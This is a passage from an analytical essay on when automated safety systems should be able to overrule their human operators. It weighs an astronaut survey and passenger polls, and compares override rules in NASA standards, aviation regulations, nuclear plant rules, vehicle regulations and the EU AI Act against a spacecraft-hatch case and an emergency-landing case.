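None of the 27 people who answered the question preferred a fully autonomous AI. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 11 of the 123 could still prefer one, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Anderson's margin of error for the whole survey, 17.6 percentage points, also assumes random sampling. The respondents were volunteers, and Anderson acknowledges that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

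The questions may also have favoured human control, because Anderson based them on a framework which already held that the crew must keep ultimate authority. "99 per cent error-free" is not a usable requirement without a definition of one attempt. A life-support program that made one decision a minute and got 99 per cent of them right would still make about 14 mistakes a day.

For the landing and module cases, the main gap in the four descriptions is that none mentions a crew member with impaired judgement. In the last one, the crew could be running short of oxygen, so the person entitled to overrule the AI might be the least able to judge it. Respondents who said "always" may not have considered an impaired colleague. They may also have pictured a chatbot. One complained that current AI tells lies confidently and would be thrown off a crew for it, but that objection hardly applies to a hatch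 program with one fixed rule.

Twenty people added comments, some more informative than the percentages. One respondent would tolerate a less reliable AI wherever a human could step in before a mistake did permanent harm. This fits the earlier argument that closing the hatch should require stronger evidence than stopping the ventilation. Another would accept a system that could not explain every decision if it had outperformed humans in tests. A third pointed out that people had been nervous about other autonomous technologies that turned out to be safer than human intervention, and expected trust in AI to grow slowly with experience. The F-16 pilots' trust grew in roughly this way.

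### Passengers

Polls of passengers mostly ask about aircraft with fewer pilots or none. In 2017 the investment bank UBS surveyed 8,000 people, and Fortune (2017) reports that 54 per cent would refuse to board a pilotless plane. Leadem reports in *Pilotless Planes Are Coming. Would You Fly in One?* that only 17 per cent would board one. The other 29 per cent gave neither answer. Half would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper, according to Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study*. Americans were the most willing, at 27 per cent, and people in France and Germany were the least.

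The three outlets disagree on what these people were refusing. Fortune calls it a remote-controlled plane, Leadem a plane flown by AI, and Fox Business a plane without a pilot. A remote-controlled aircraft has a human pilot on the ground, so someone could reasonably accept one and refuse another.

Two years later, a poll for the engineering software company ANSYS seemed to find the opposite. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports that the poll covered more than 22,000 people in 11 markets. About 70 per cent said they would fly in an autonomous aircraft at some point in their lives, and 58 per cent said they would within ten years. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. People can more easily say yes to a flight ten years away, because they can assume that engineers will have solved the problems by then. ANSYS also sells software to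 companies that develop such aircraft.

*Passengers reject single-pilot flights*, a press release from the Australian and International Pilots Association (AIPA), reports that 89 per cent of Australians would feel less safe with one pilot than with two or more. Petersen (2023) covered the poll that November in *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?*. The association represents people whose jobs depend on keeping a second pilot in the cockpit, but that doesn't make the result wrong. Many passengers who would feel less safe might still take a single-pilot flight if it were cheaper.

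None of these polls asked whether passengers would want a machine to take control from a pilot who was unfit to fly. Answers about pilotless airliners are poor evidence on that question, because an emergency landing system adds a safeguard to a flight with a human pilot instead of removing the pilot. The two passengers in the landing case are already flying with a single pilot. Someone who would never board a pilotless aircraft could still want a machine to take over when the only pilot is confused, and distrust of single-pilot flights might make them want it more.

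The polls, conducted in 2017, 2019 and 2023, also predate Autoland's first real emergency landing in December 2025 and the attack in the Flydubai cockpit in September 2026. They can't show whether the landing made passengers trust automation more or whether the attack made them trust pilots less.

### Whether acceptance justifies an override

Whether pilots accept a system matters to its designer, even if their acceptance doesn't justify overriding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system nobody can cancel prevents 95 per cent of crashes when it is on, but pilots dislike it so much that they switch it off before half of their flights. It would then prevent about 48 per cent of crashes overall. A system that pilots can cancel might prevent only 80 per cent when it is on, but if they leave it on for nine flights in ten, it would prevent 72 per cent overall.

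Acceptance is much weaker as a moral justification. F-16 pilots trusted Auto-GCAS only moderately in the first year and almost completely in the third. If their acceptance justified overrides, pulling up an unconscious pilot would have been hard to defend in the first year and fine by the third, even though it would have saved his life in either year. Over that time, the pilots learned more about the system and it worked better. Their early doubts were reasonable because they reflected the system's errors, but only the errors themselves counted against it.

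Trust can also change more than the evidence justifies. One rescue video did much to win pilots over, and a video of one bad pull-up could have damaged their trust as much, though neither would show how often the system makes mistakes.

Acceptance has more moral weight when it comes from the people who bear the risk. A fighter pilot in a single-seat aircraft bears most of the risk of both wrong and missed overrides, so it is fair to give that pilot's opinion a lot of weight. An airline passenger bears the risk and has no control over the aircraft, but can choose not to fly. People under the flight path cannot opt out, and none of these surveys asked them. A majority cannot consent for them, or for the roughly 30 per cent in the ANSYS poll who did not say they would fly. A survey answer also isn't prior consent, because the respondent has not agreed to a particular aircraft, sensor or error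 rate.

F-16 pilots' behaviour matched their stated wishes fairly well. Some units flew with the system off when trust was low, but built it into their training when trust was high. The evidence from Autoland is similar. Owners have paid to add it to existing aircraft, and the crew over Colorado left it on, though they had few alternatives. Astronauts have had no comparable chance to act on what they told Anderson, because no spacecraft has tried to overrule an impaired crew member who refused. Passengers' answers are also untested, because no airline sells tickets for pilotless flights.

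The fighter pilots trust a machine that they can still overrule, which is consistent with the astronauts' demand for the same power. Their trust is therefore not evidence for a system that ignores a conscious pilot's refusal. The closest evidence on such a system comes from the simulator, where drivers were reluctant to let the computer block their steering. They answered just after experiencing the block, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain their reluctance.

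Anderson asked respondents whether a human should be able to overrule the machine, and most people answering that question will imagine themselves as the human. It would be better to ask each crew member two questions: whether they want the power to keep the hatch open when the alarm sounds and they are inside, and whether they want a colleague to have that power when they are on the other side and the gas is moving towards them. The second question should then be repeated for a colleague who sounds confused. Someone who wants the power for themselves but not for a colleague is asking for a personal exception, which a designer cannot write into a rule for the whole crew.

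## Rules that set who has the final say

Most of the astronauts surveyed wanted a human always to be able to override the machine. NASA's rules already give crews much of that power, subject to a condition, while the rules for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars divide authority differently. Few of the people who wrote these rules were considering a machine that can object to an operator's command. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observed that most standards of the time contained little, if anything, about autonomy. The reasons for a rule are therefore often more useful to a designer than its wording.

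### When a crew can override its spacecraft

NASA (2023) published its technical requirements for crewed spacecraft as a standard numbered NASA-STD-8719.29. NASA's *8000* list of safety standards still shows the first version, with no later revision. Three of the requirements affect who has the final say:

- The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automated abort, when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".
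- During a launch, the spacecraft must monitor the rocket and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure.
- The system must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophic event, even if some other part has already failed.

A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or destroys a major part of the vehicle in a way that could do so.

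NASA gives the crew an override because software at the highest level controls so much. Engineers can rarely prove that complex software is free of hazardous behaviour, so a related requirement is that the vehicle have some way to limit the damage. The automatic abort exists because a failing rocket leaves too little time for anyone to decide. The crew and ground control must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The third requirement protects against mistaken operator input, which NASA's software handbook lists as one of the main causes of software misbehaviour.

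The three rules fit together because they deal with different mistakes. The automatic abort acts when the crew has no time to, as on Soyuz MS-10. The override lets the crew correct automation that is acting wrongly. The rule on slips also applies to the override, so that a crew member cannot cancel a necessary abort by accidentally knocking a switch. A cover or a second button would prevent such accidents, but it would also slow down a crew with a good reason to cancel.

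The hard case is an automated abort that the crew wants to stop, because someone has to decide whether stopping it would be catastrophic. NASA leaves this to the programme and its independent technical authorities, who decide how to apply the clause and record their decision in a certification plan before the flight. This is much better than letting the software decide at the time, because a faulty sensor that triggered a needless abort would also make cancelling it look catastrophic, and the crew would lose the override when they needed it. On STS-51-F, the crew could inhibit the temperature limits even though the sensors were indicating danger.

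Deciding in advance by phase of flight avoids this problem, and NASA already does so for steering. It requires that the crew be able to fly the spacecraft by hand. It allows an exception during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch if the margins for structural loads and heating are so tight that the crew could only follow the automatic guidance anyway.

NASA (2024) kept the override clause almost word for word in its requirements for deep-space missions. It also said that designers' first priority should be to prevent human errors, followed by making them less likely and helping people correct them, and then limiting their effects. An inhibit like the one SpaceShipTwo lacked falls under the first priority.

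### NASA's rules applied to the two cases

Closing a hatch is a change of configuration, so the crew member in the module would normally have the power to stop it. The clause does not give her that power if using it would cause a catastrophic event. If the leak is real, leaving the hatch open could kill her colleagues, but closing it could kill her, and either would be a catastrophic event. The condition covers only the harm from interrupting the machine, not the harm from letting it continue.

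The rule works better when designers apply it to one step at a time. If the ventilation is off, holding the hatch open for another minute is unlikely to be catastrophic, but restarting the ventilation might be. The operator could therefore stop the hatch from closing but could not restart the airflow. The ethical argument and the calculations led to the same division of authority.

The clause also gives the override to "the crew", which includes her colleagues on the other side of the hatch. If they order it shut while she orders it open, the program needs a rule for which order to follow. A code of conduct makes the commander of the International Space Station responsible for the crew's safety, so the program could give the commander's order priority and leave the decision to a person.

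The rule on slips protects her if she presses the stop button by accident, but it does little if she deliberately gives a wrong order. NASA defines human error as an action the person did not intend, or a failure to perform a prescribed action properly. If no procedure tells her to leave, her deliberate refusal falls outside that definition, even if the gas has affected her judgement.

NASA's *HR-39*, a page of guidance on autonomous operation, requires a vehicle to be able to make itself safe when the crew is unavailable or incapacitated. This goes further than the standard itself, which defines autonomy only as independence from Earth. Under the guidance, a crew member's silence would not stop the program from acting. However, NASA's requirements have no category for someone who can give an order but can't judge the danger.

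The same gap appears in the landing case. NASA's standard doesn't apply to private aircraft, but a designer might borrow its override clause. Returning control to the pilot in level flight isn't catastrophic in itself, because the aircraft flies on. The danger comes later, from what he decides or fails to do. If the clause covered only the handover, he would always get control back, but if it also covered what he is likely to do next, the system would have to assess his judgement, and the standard provides no way to do that.

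### The pilot's final authority

Under the US rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as needed to meet it, and may later have to explain this in writing. The rule links responsibility to authority, as Billings did, but includes no argument for the link.

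This legal authority stops a controller or passenger from claiming to be in charge, but it doesn't settle what the controls must physically allow. It would not by itself prevent a manufacturer from building a system that the pilot cannot switch off.

It also gives the pilot in the landing case less support than he might expect. He may break rules only as far as the emergency requires, and another US rule, 14 CFR 91.211, requires him to use supplemental oxygen whenever the cabin pressure is equivalent to an altitude above 14,000 feet, and after 30 minutes above 12,500 feet. If the cabin is at 15,000 feet and he is not wearing a mask, he is breaking that rule even if he feels fit to fly.

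That rule supports the earlier suggestion that the emergency system could keep descending until the pilot puts on a mask, because the law would require one if the gauge were right. A healthy pilot with a broken gauge could put one on in seconds. A confused pilot might do so too, and after a few minutes of oxygen his refusal would be more trustworthy.

Certification rules deal with the physical controls. For large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329 requires a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot while holding the controls. The autopilot also must not create a hazard when the pilots push against it. The older rule for small aircraft let manufacturers choose between an autopilot that the pilots could disconnect quickly and one that a single pilot could overpower.

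A 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, showed that pilots don't necessarily have the final say just because they can push against an autopilot. The co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach, and the autopilot responded by trimming the tail to raise it. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. For pilots to have the final say, their force on the controls must stop the autopilot from opposing them, or at least not increase its opposition.

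These rules are based on trusting the pilot over the automated system. Garmin's Autoland fits them because the pilot can cancel it with one button. However, regulators have also accepted Airbus's hard protections. The US regulator wrote special conditions for these because its ordinary rules did not cover them. A pilot can therefore have final legal authority but be unable to exceed a limit with the sidestick.

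The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation by task, since an aircraft may automate one task fully and another hardly at all:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
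| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The framework is a non-binding first proposal, but its last two categories are useful here. Alternative automation may have gaps because the pilot can do the task when the automation cannot, while autonomous automation must behave appropriately in every possible condition because no one can step in.

Autoland seems to be alternative automation. Without its disconnect button, landing would become an autonomous task, and Autoland could not meet the standard for such a task because it cannot detect other aircraft or a blocked runway. Overriding the pilot only during the descent would be easier to justify, because designers would have to make only that task autonomous.

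The FAA's reasons mostly favour keeping the pilot involved. Pilots manage situations that designers did not anticipate, and fully automating a task can prevent them from doing so. Traditional methods of assessing failures also ignore how much pilots' behaviour varies. But according to the framework, automation has reduced collisions and losses of control, and pilots lose skills they seldom use.

It also asks designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", since treating automation as a person can mislead people about its abilities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), by contrast, uses "teaming" in its guidance on machine learning. EASA classifies applications on a scale from full user authority to none, and the requirements increase as the user's authority decreases. The two regulators disagree more about the word than about the principle that systems need more proof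 when humans have less authority over them.

### Why airliners still carry two pilots

US rules require at least two pilots on every airline flight, and European rules require two on passenger jets. The second pilot also protects against an unfit commander, because they can ask a question, notice that the answer is strange and take the controls. The emergency landing case requires this sort of judgement.

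Aircraft makers have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually in having only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned research on both. The research, published in 2025, found that reduced crews could not be shown to be as safe as two pilots in today's cockpits. Unsolved problems included incapacitation, drowsiness, grogginess just after waking and the loss of cross-checking. EASA has since focused more on "smart cockpit" equipment that would support two pilots.

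The FAA's framework covers plans for one person to manage several drones, but it does not cover smaller airline crews. The American two-pilot rule therefore still applies, even if the framework's categories might permit fewer pilots.

The European finding is relevant to overrides because a single-pilot airliner would need a reliable detector of pilot incapacitation and a system to act on it. If regulators will not accept such a detector as a replacement for the second pilot, its signal is also doubtful as the only reason for overruling a pilot who objects. The detector could still be useful as an addition on a light aircraft that already flies with one pilot. Requiring the landing system to match a second pilot before it can be installed would leave the two passengers with neither a second pilot nor a landing system.

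### Nuclear plants and the right to interrupt

US design criteria require a nuclear plant's protection system to start automatically when the reactor approaches its safety limits. The fastest response is a reactor trip, which inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction. Operators must also be able to trip the reactor themselves. They don't need anyone else's agreement, because an unnecessary trip interrupts electricity generation and causes some wear on the plant, while a missed one could damage the fuel.

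Plants usually measure each important quantity through several separate channels and act only when enough of them agree. Suppose that two of four channels must agree, and that each gives a false signal in 1 per cent of checks and misses 1 per cent of real dangers. If the errors are independent:

- A false trip requires at least two false signals, with a probability of about 6 × 0.01² × 0.99², or 0.0006.
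- A missed trip requires at least three misses, with a probability of about 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99, or 0.000004.

The vote reduces both kinds of error at once, which changing a single sensor's alarm threshold cannot do. The module in the constructed case depends on one disputed sensor. With four good sensors, the program would be much more justified in acting against the crew member. It would also have less need to, because last week's false reading would not have triggered anything.

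IEEE 603, a widely used engineering standard, adds a rule that US regulations have adopted. Once a protective action begins, it must continue to completion, and only an operator's deliberate action can then return the system to normal. This prevents a flickering signal, or a danger that briefly seems to pass, from leaving the plant with half its valves moved and half its pumps running.

The standard allows designers to provide for deliberate interventions by operators, so the rule is not a complete ban on human interference. The completion requirement alone would not necessarily have stopped the operators at Three Mile Island, because they reduced the emergency cooling deliberately.

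In April 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed that problem by instructing operators of similar plants not to override automatic safety actions unless continuing them would make the plant unsafe. Before reducing emergency cooling, operators normally had to let it run for 20 minutes and confirm that the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point.

These instructions left the operators with physical control, but they were no longer allowed to use it just because they believed the system held too much water. They had to show that it did, using measurements that did not depend on their theory of what had gone wrong. The Commission could therefore raise the standard for a human override without judging anyone's state of mind.

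The grace period is the time after an accident begins in which a plant must stay safe without any action by operators. Designers commonly assume 30 minutes, and some newer plants, such as the Westinghouse AP1000, rely on gravity and natural circulation to last 72 hours. People need this time to work out what is happening, which is also the reason Bainbridge gave for automatic shutdown. Operators may still act during the grace period, but they can safely wait, which makes a hasty and mistaken intervention less tempting.

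US nuclear rules also give plants an emergency power like the pilot's. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence conditions when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously protect them as well. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. This approval is practical because a control room always has someone to ask, whereas a pilot can act alone because a small aircraft may not.

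Both nuclear rules would need changes before they suited the module. Running a reactor trip to completion seldom hurts the people in the control room, but a hatch that closes without stopping could crush or trap someone. The program could complete the ventilation shutdown even if a sensor flickers, but allow the hatch's closing to be interrupted. To provide a grace period, the module would need equipment that lets a person inside survive for, say, 30 minutes just by putting on a mask. That would reduce the harm from closing the hatch, whether or not the closure was right, and give the crew time to argue.

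The aircraft currently has no comparable grace period. It may have fuel for hours, but low oxygen can disable the pilot within minutes. An automatic descent is the closest a designer could come to giving the pilot a grace period.

### Cars whose drivers may be unfit

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty of 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is physically and mentally fit and able to control the vehicle at all times. The treaty assumes that the person responsible for the vehicle is also steering it.

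Two amendments have loosened this. The first, in force since 2016, accepts systems that influence how a car moves if they comply with international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A system that meets the regulations therefore doesn't have to let the driver override it. The second, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. It applies only within the countries that allow such systems.

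The detailed regulations come from the United Nations. Regulation 79, on steering, permits a function that brings a car to a safe stop if its driver becomes unresponsive. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, goes further into what the car must know about the driver:

1. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds.
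2. When it needs the driver to take over, it asks. If there is no response, it may begin to stop after 10 seconds.
3. The driver can take over by steering, but the force and duration required depend partly on whether the driver seems attentive.
4. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay giving up control until the immediate risk of a collision has passed.

The third and fourth provisions are closer to the constructed cases than any rule for spacecraft or aircraft. One makes the driver's power to override depend on evidence about the driver, and the other lets the machine prevail for a few seconds over a driver who is trying to intervene. Together they provide soft protection that adapts to the driver, followed by brief hard protection when no time is left.

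Attentiveness is still a poor measure of judgement. A drunk driver may look straight ahead and grip the wheel firmly, and a pilot short of oxygen may answer every prompt. As a last resort, a car can usually stop safely enough, but an aircraft in flight has no such option. The regulation could give the machine this power partly because stopping is a simple action.

Japan has also given passengers a role. Its transport ministry issued guidelines in 2016 for systems that stop a bus when the driver becomes ill. On coaches made by Hino, a passenger can press an emergency button, and the coach begins to brake about three seconds later unless the driver cancels. The delay lets a healthy driver correct a passenger's mistake, but a confused driver can also cancel a stop that is needed, a weakness the system shares with Autoland's disconnect button.

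The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. Congress set the country's most far-reaching rule on unfit drivers in a 2021 infrastructure law, which orders the road-safety regulator to require technology in new cars that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The system may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol or do both, but it must work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube. Congress cited an estimate that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

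The regulator asked for public comment in January 2024 and missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Carmakers get at least two years to comply after the regulator issues the rule, so the mandate did not apply to any new car on sale in late 2026.

The law is unusual because it makes impairment itself the reason for taking control away, and it doesn't give the driver a right to overrule the finding. False alarms are also a serious obstacle because the law would cover so many trips. If people take 500 million car trips a day, to use a round number, a detector that wrongly flagged a sober driver on one trip in 1,000 would interfere with half a million of them. Most of those drivers would only be delayed, but some would be taking a child to hospital or escaping a fire.

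The words "prevent or limit" let the regulator choose how a car intervenes, which could reduce the harm. Refusing to start a parked car is easier to justify than slowing one down on a motorway, which creates its own danger. A car could also limit its speed while still letting the driver leave a burning neighbourhood. Similarly, in the landing case, intervening does the least harm before take-off, when the system can refuse to let an unfit pilot depart.

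### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against trusting it too readily, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and bring it to a stop in a safe state. The stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

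The article limits the human's right to have the last word. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so the article doesn't require an identical stop button everywhere. The stop must also lead to a safe state, so switching off an aircraft's system in flight would not count if nobody fit to fly remained.

The article also does not specify who the overseer is. The Act requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A controller on the ground could meet that description even when a pilot short of oxygen may not. A system could therefore override the pilot and still keep a human in charge by obeying a qualified person on the ground.

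Neither constructed case falls squarely under Article 14. The Act leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own safety laws, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as the hatch program. If the station used a learned model to estimate the chance of a leak, a law like this one might require human oversight of that model, but it would not require oversight of the fixed rule that closes the hatch on someone.
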